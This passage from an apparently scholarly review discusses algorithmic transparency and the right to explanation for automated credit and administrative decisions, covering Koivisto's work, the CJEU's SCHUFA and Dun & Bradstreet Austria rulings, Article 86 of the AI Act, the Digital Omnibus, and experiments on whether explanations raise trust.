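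De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht thus recommend something close to the trade-off that Koivisto describes. They advise an authority that wants acceptance to publish its reasons and keep much of the process to itself. The obvious danger is that the authority will compose reasons afterwards to look good. They reply that officials who expect to justify a decision will think harder before making it, and that even lobbyists behind closed doors have to offer respectable arguments. Neither point would help an applicant whose lender sends true but selective explanations. But de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would let auditors and researchers examine the algorithms, so they disagree with Busuioc and colleagues mainly about what the general public should get.

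Olsen and colleagues care more about whether a person can challenge a decision than about whether she likes it. Their example is a Danish parent who asks the municipality to replace earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The law requires the illness to be "serious, chronic or long-term". If the municipality refuses, it should name the legal basis, state the important facts and explain how the two connect. Nobody would expect it to describe the caseworker's brain activity, and Olsen and colleagues think a description of the algorithm's calculations would be just as irrelevant.

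They find support in the case law on human decisions. In *Hentrich v France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights objected to an administrative decision because its reasons were too "summary and general" for the applicant to mount a reasoned challenge. This test is close to the standard that Selbst and Powles proposed for the GDPR, and it does not refer to the decision-maker's inner workings.

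Their "administrative Turing test" is meant to keep computer-drafted decisions up to this standard. In perhaps 10 per cent of cases, a caseworker and an algorithm would each draft a decision. A second caseworker, without knowing which was which, would finalise the more convincing draft, and the result would go into the algorithm's training data. The human drafts are partly meant to stop the algorithm from learning only from its own past output.

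The test could catch poor reasoning in individual cases, but a convincing draft may still leave out what produced the result. If the algorithm refuses borderline claims more often in one district, each draft can include a plausible medical reason for the refusal. Only a comparison across many cases would expose the pattern. Olsen and colleagues treat data quality as a separate issue, but in the Dutch scandal the injustice lay in the pattern across cases.

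Their proposal also concerns systems in which a human signs every decision, and they left full automation to later studies. Koivisto's paper is about decisions made without human influence, where there is no caseworker to question. An authority could apply the same duty to give reasons to those decisions, but someone would have to answer for the reasons afterwards. Cambridge University Press published the paper by Olsen and colleagues as a book chapter in 2021, and two of its four authors have since returned to the subject. The title of Slosser and Olsen's 2025 paper, *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, indicates that they defend legal explanations even though AI has no motives of its own.

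### How scholars cite the paper

Busuioc and colleagues draw substantially on the 2020 paper, citing it in six footnotes for the definition of transparency, the link between seeing and understanding, and the warning about explanations. They do not quote Koivisto's main claim, that transparency is inherently performative, and accepting it would be awkward for their argument. They cite *The Transparency Paradox* only once.

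Other references are less substantial. Koivisto cites the paper in *The Digital Rear Window* when she asks whether opening black boxes would show people how algorithms produce their realities. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, mention Koivisto in passing, but with the date 2022, the year of the book, so the mention should not count as a citation of the working paper. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, asks a question about automated decisions very close to Koivisto's, but the similarity is not evidence of influence.

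## The right to explanation in courts, legislation and experiments, 2022–2026

Two rulings on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have largely settled the dispute over the right to explanation. In both cases, a company turned a woman down because of her score, and the credit bureau would not tell her how it had calculated the score.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The first ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.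 Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand information from SCHUFA about the logic behind her score. She could perhaps demand it from the bank, but banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

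In December 2023 the CJEU held that such a score is a decision under Article 22. The judges found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The judges said a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection.

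This makes it harder for companies to escape the GDPR by having a person sign off on what a score has already determined. The judges also held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" on solely automated decisions, rather than only a right to object to them, so a credit bureau needs one of the exceptions even if nobody complains.

National law can provide such an exception, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that German law did, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The German law forbids scores based only on address data and requires companies that use addresses to notify people beforehand. This notice would have told the applicant to the invented lender that it used her address, but not that her address lowered her score by ten points.

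MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that, under the ruling, whether a score is a decision depends mainly on what lenders do with it. The same score may be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but only preparation for one at a bank whose staff weigh it against payslips. An applicant may therefore need to know how the bank uses the score before she can establish that anyone owes her an explanation.

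### What a company has to explain

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which the court found insufficient. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the judgment.

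CK then sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. According to the expert, this included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

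CK had very good credit standing according to the information the company sent her, but the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of her actual profile. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much information a company must give people, whether they must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". CK could require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to produce her credit profile.

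The judges first compared the wording of the GDPR in different languages. Some versions require useful or relevant information, others important information, and the English "meaningful" can also suggest that people should be able to understand it. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered Article 12, which requires companies to give information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. They gave most weight to the purpose of the right, because people cannot effectively contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) allows, without understanding the reasons for it. They also used Recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had dismissed as non-binding, to help interpret a binding article.

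A company therefore cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. It must make clear which of the person's data it used, however complicated the system is. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

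Selbst and Powles defended much the same reading in 2017, including the test of whether the information helps someone contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues were wrong about the scope of Article 15, but the EU's highest court now regards the counterfactuals they proposed as an alternative as a possible way to comply.

The judges objected to companies sending a complex formula on its own, but did not forbid them to disclose formulas. The invented lender's formula has only three terms, so sending it with a few sentences of explanation might well be enough.

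### Trade secrets and the new intermediaries

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a supervisory authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes its answer contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the protected information to that authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been much more generous to SCHUFA in 2014.

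In one respect, the ruling confirms Koivisto's worry about dependence on intermediaries. The company that made the decision also writes the explanation, and CK has no general right to the formula, which a statistician could use to recalculate her score.

CK also doesn't get everything she would need to verify the explanation. The judges pointed out that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that the company must explain any difference between her actual profile and the result it gave her. But they did not require the company to hand over the comparison scores that the expert wanted. The contradiction in her case was obvious because the operator had refused a supposedly excellent customer, but a false explanation that fitted the refusal would be much harder to catch.

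The ruling also strengthens the position of intermediaries who do not work for the company. A judge who can appoint an expert and examine the formula has no interest in making the score look good, so Koivisto's objection is much stronger against the company's letter than against the court. However, the court becomes involved only if someone complains or the company invokes secrecy. A company that sends a short, plausible letter and claims no secrets may never have to show its model to anyone.

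The requirement to identify the data used also limits selective counterfactuals. The invented lender could no longer tell its applicant only that a higher income would have got her the loan. It would have to reveal that it had used her address too, which might make her suspicious. It is less clear whether it would have to reveal the ten-point deduction, and a national court would have to decide.

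*"Please understand we cannot provide further information"* (2022), by Wulf and Seizov, examines the content and transparency of the AI disclosures that the GDPR requires. SCHUFA gave OQ an answer similar to the paper's title. After the ruling, such an answer is no longer lawful by itself, but CK's experience suggests that a legal right can take years to enforce. More than five years passed between her victory in the Austrian court and the judgment in Luxembourg.

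### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right still applies only to solely automated decisions. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains a right to explanation without this condition. Under the current text, published as *Article 86* by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person may ask for an explanation if a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, makes a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The annex covers areas such as employment, education, migration, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. It also covers critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it.

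The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Solely automated, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
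| Who explains | The controller, such as a credit bureau | The deployer, such as a bank |
| What they explain | How they actually used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is therefore most useful to people the GDPR may not help, such as the applicant whose bank weighs her score against her payslips. But it entitles her to an explanation from the bank, which may not know how the bureau calculated the score. The bank could truthfully reply that the score was one of three factors and was too low. That reply would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but tell her almost nothing about why she scored badly.

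The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a more demanding interpretation of Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet also applies to this article, because both rights are supposed to help people exercise other rights. BEUC thinks an explanation should let consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to a market surveillance authority. It recommends that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons if they refuse one. It fears that without clear guidelines the right will become "a purely formal obligation".

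The argument from purpose is persuasive, but BEUC reads the phrase "main elements of the decision" very broadly. A bank can describe how it reached a refusal without knowing that the system's training data were biased. Even if it knew, it would have little reason to tell a customer who might sue. An authority with access to the system should be responsible for finding such bias.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the company if necessary. But several member states had yet to appoint their market surveillance authorities in the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

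### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was proposed by the Commission in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the text of Article 86, but it makes it hard to determine when the article starts to apply.

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given that date for Article 86, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU did not expressly change it. They postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which cover how high-risk systems are classified and the duties of those who supply and use them. For the systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies.

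People probably cannot use the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. For systems put on the market before then, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this means that a bank could keep using an unchanged scoring system indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Court of Justice may adopt a reading more favourable to applicants, but the literal one makes the GDPR right considerably more important for now.

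The Commission's package of November 2025 also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate loan refusals, but would not by itself remove the duty to explain them.

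These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council was then to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 and the two CJEU rulings stand until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

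### Do explanations make decisions more acceptable?

Courts can decide what people are entitled to know, but it takes empirical research to find out whether knowing it makes them accept a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with two invented scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments separated two kinds of transparency: whether outsiders could access the algorithm, and whether the authority explained its decision.

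Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human official involved, though the results differed between the two scenarios. These findings support Koivisto's doubts about disclosure, since making an algorithm accessible was not enough to win people's trust. They fit less well with her broader claim that transparency cannot legitimise automated decisions, at least if legitimacy means acceptance, because explanations did increase trust.

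The finding is less reassuring if legitimacy means justification. Participants could not check whether the explanations were true, so a misleading one might have worked just as well. An authority that only wanted to be trusted could therefore settle for the controlled disclosure Koivisto describes in the truth–legitimacy trade-off.

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2023) showed people short descriptions of decisions by companies and asked how legitimate the decisions seemed. The descriptions varied in the importance of the decision, its outcome, the data behind it and the safeguards around it. Notices telling people about the algorithm did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate, and neither did impact assessments. A chance to appeal made them seem more legitimate when the outcome was bad. This fits the view of Busuioc and colleagues that disclosure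 achieves little unless someone can act on it.

The benefit largely disappeared when the company had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as race or the day of the week. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal process made up for using such a factor. Researchers tell participants in such an experiment which factors the company used, but a real company can leave an embarrassing factor out of its letter.
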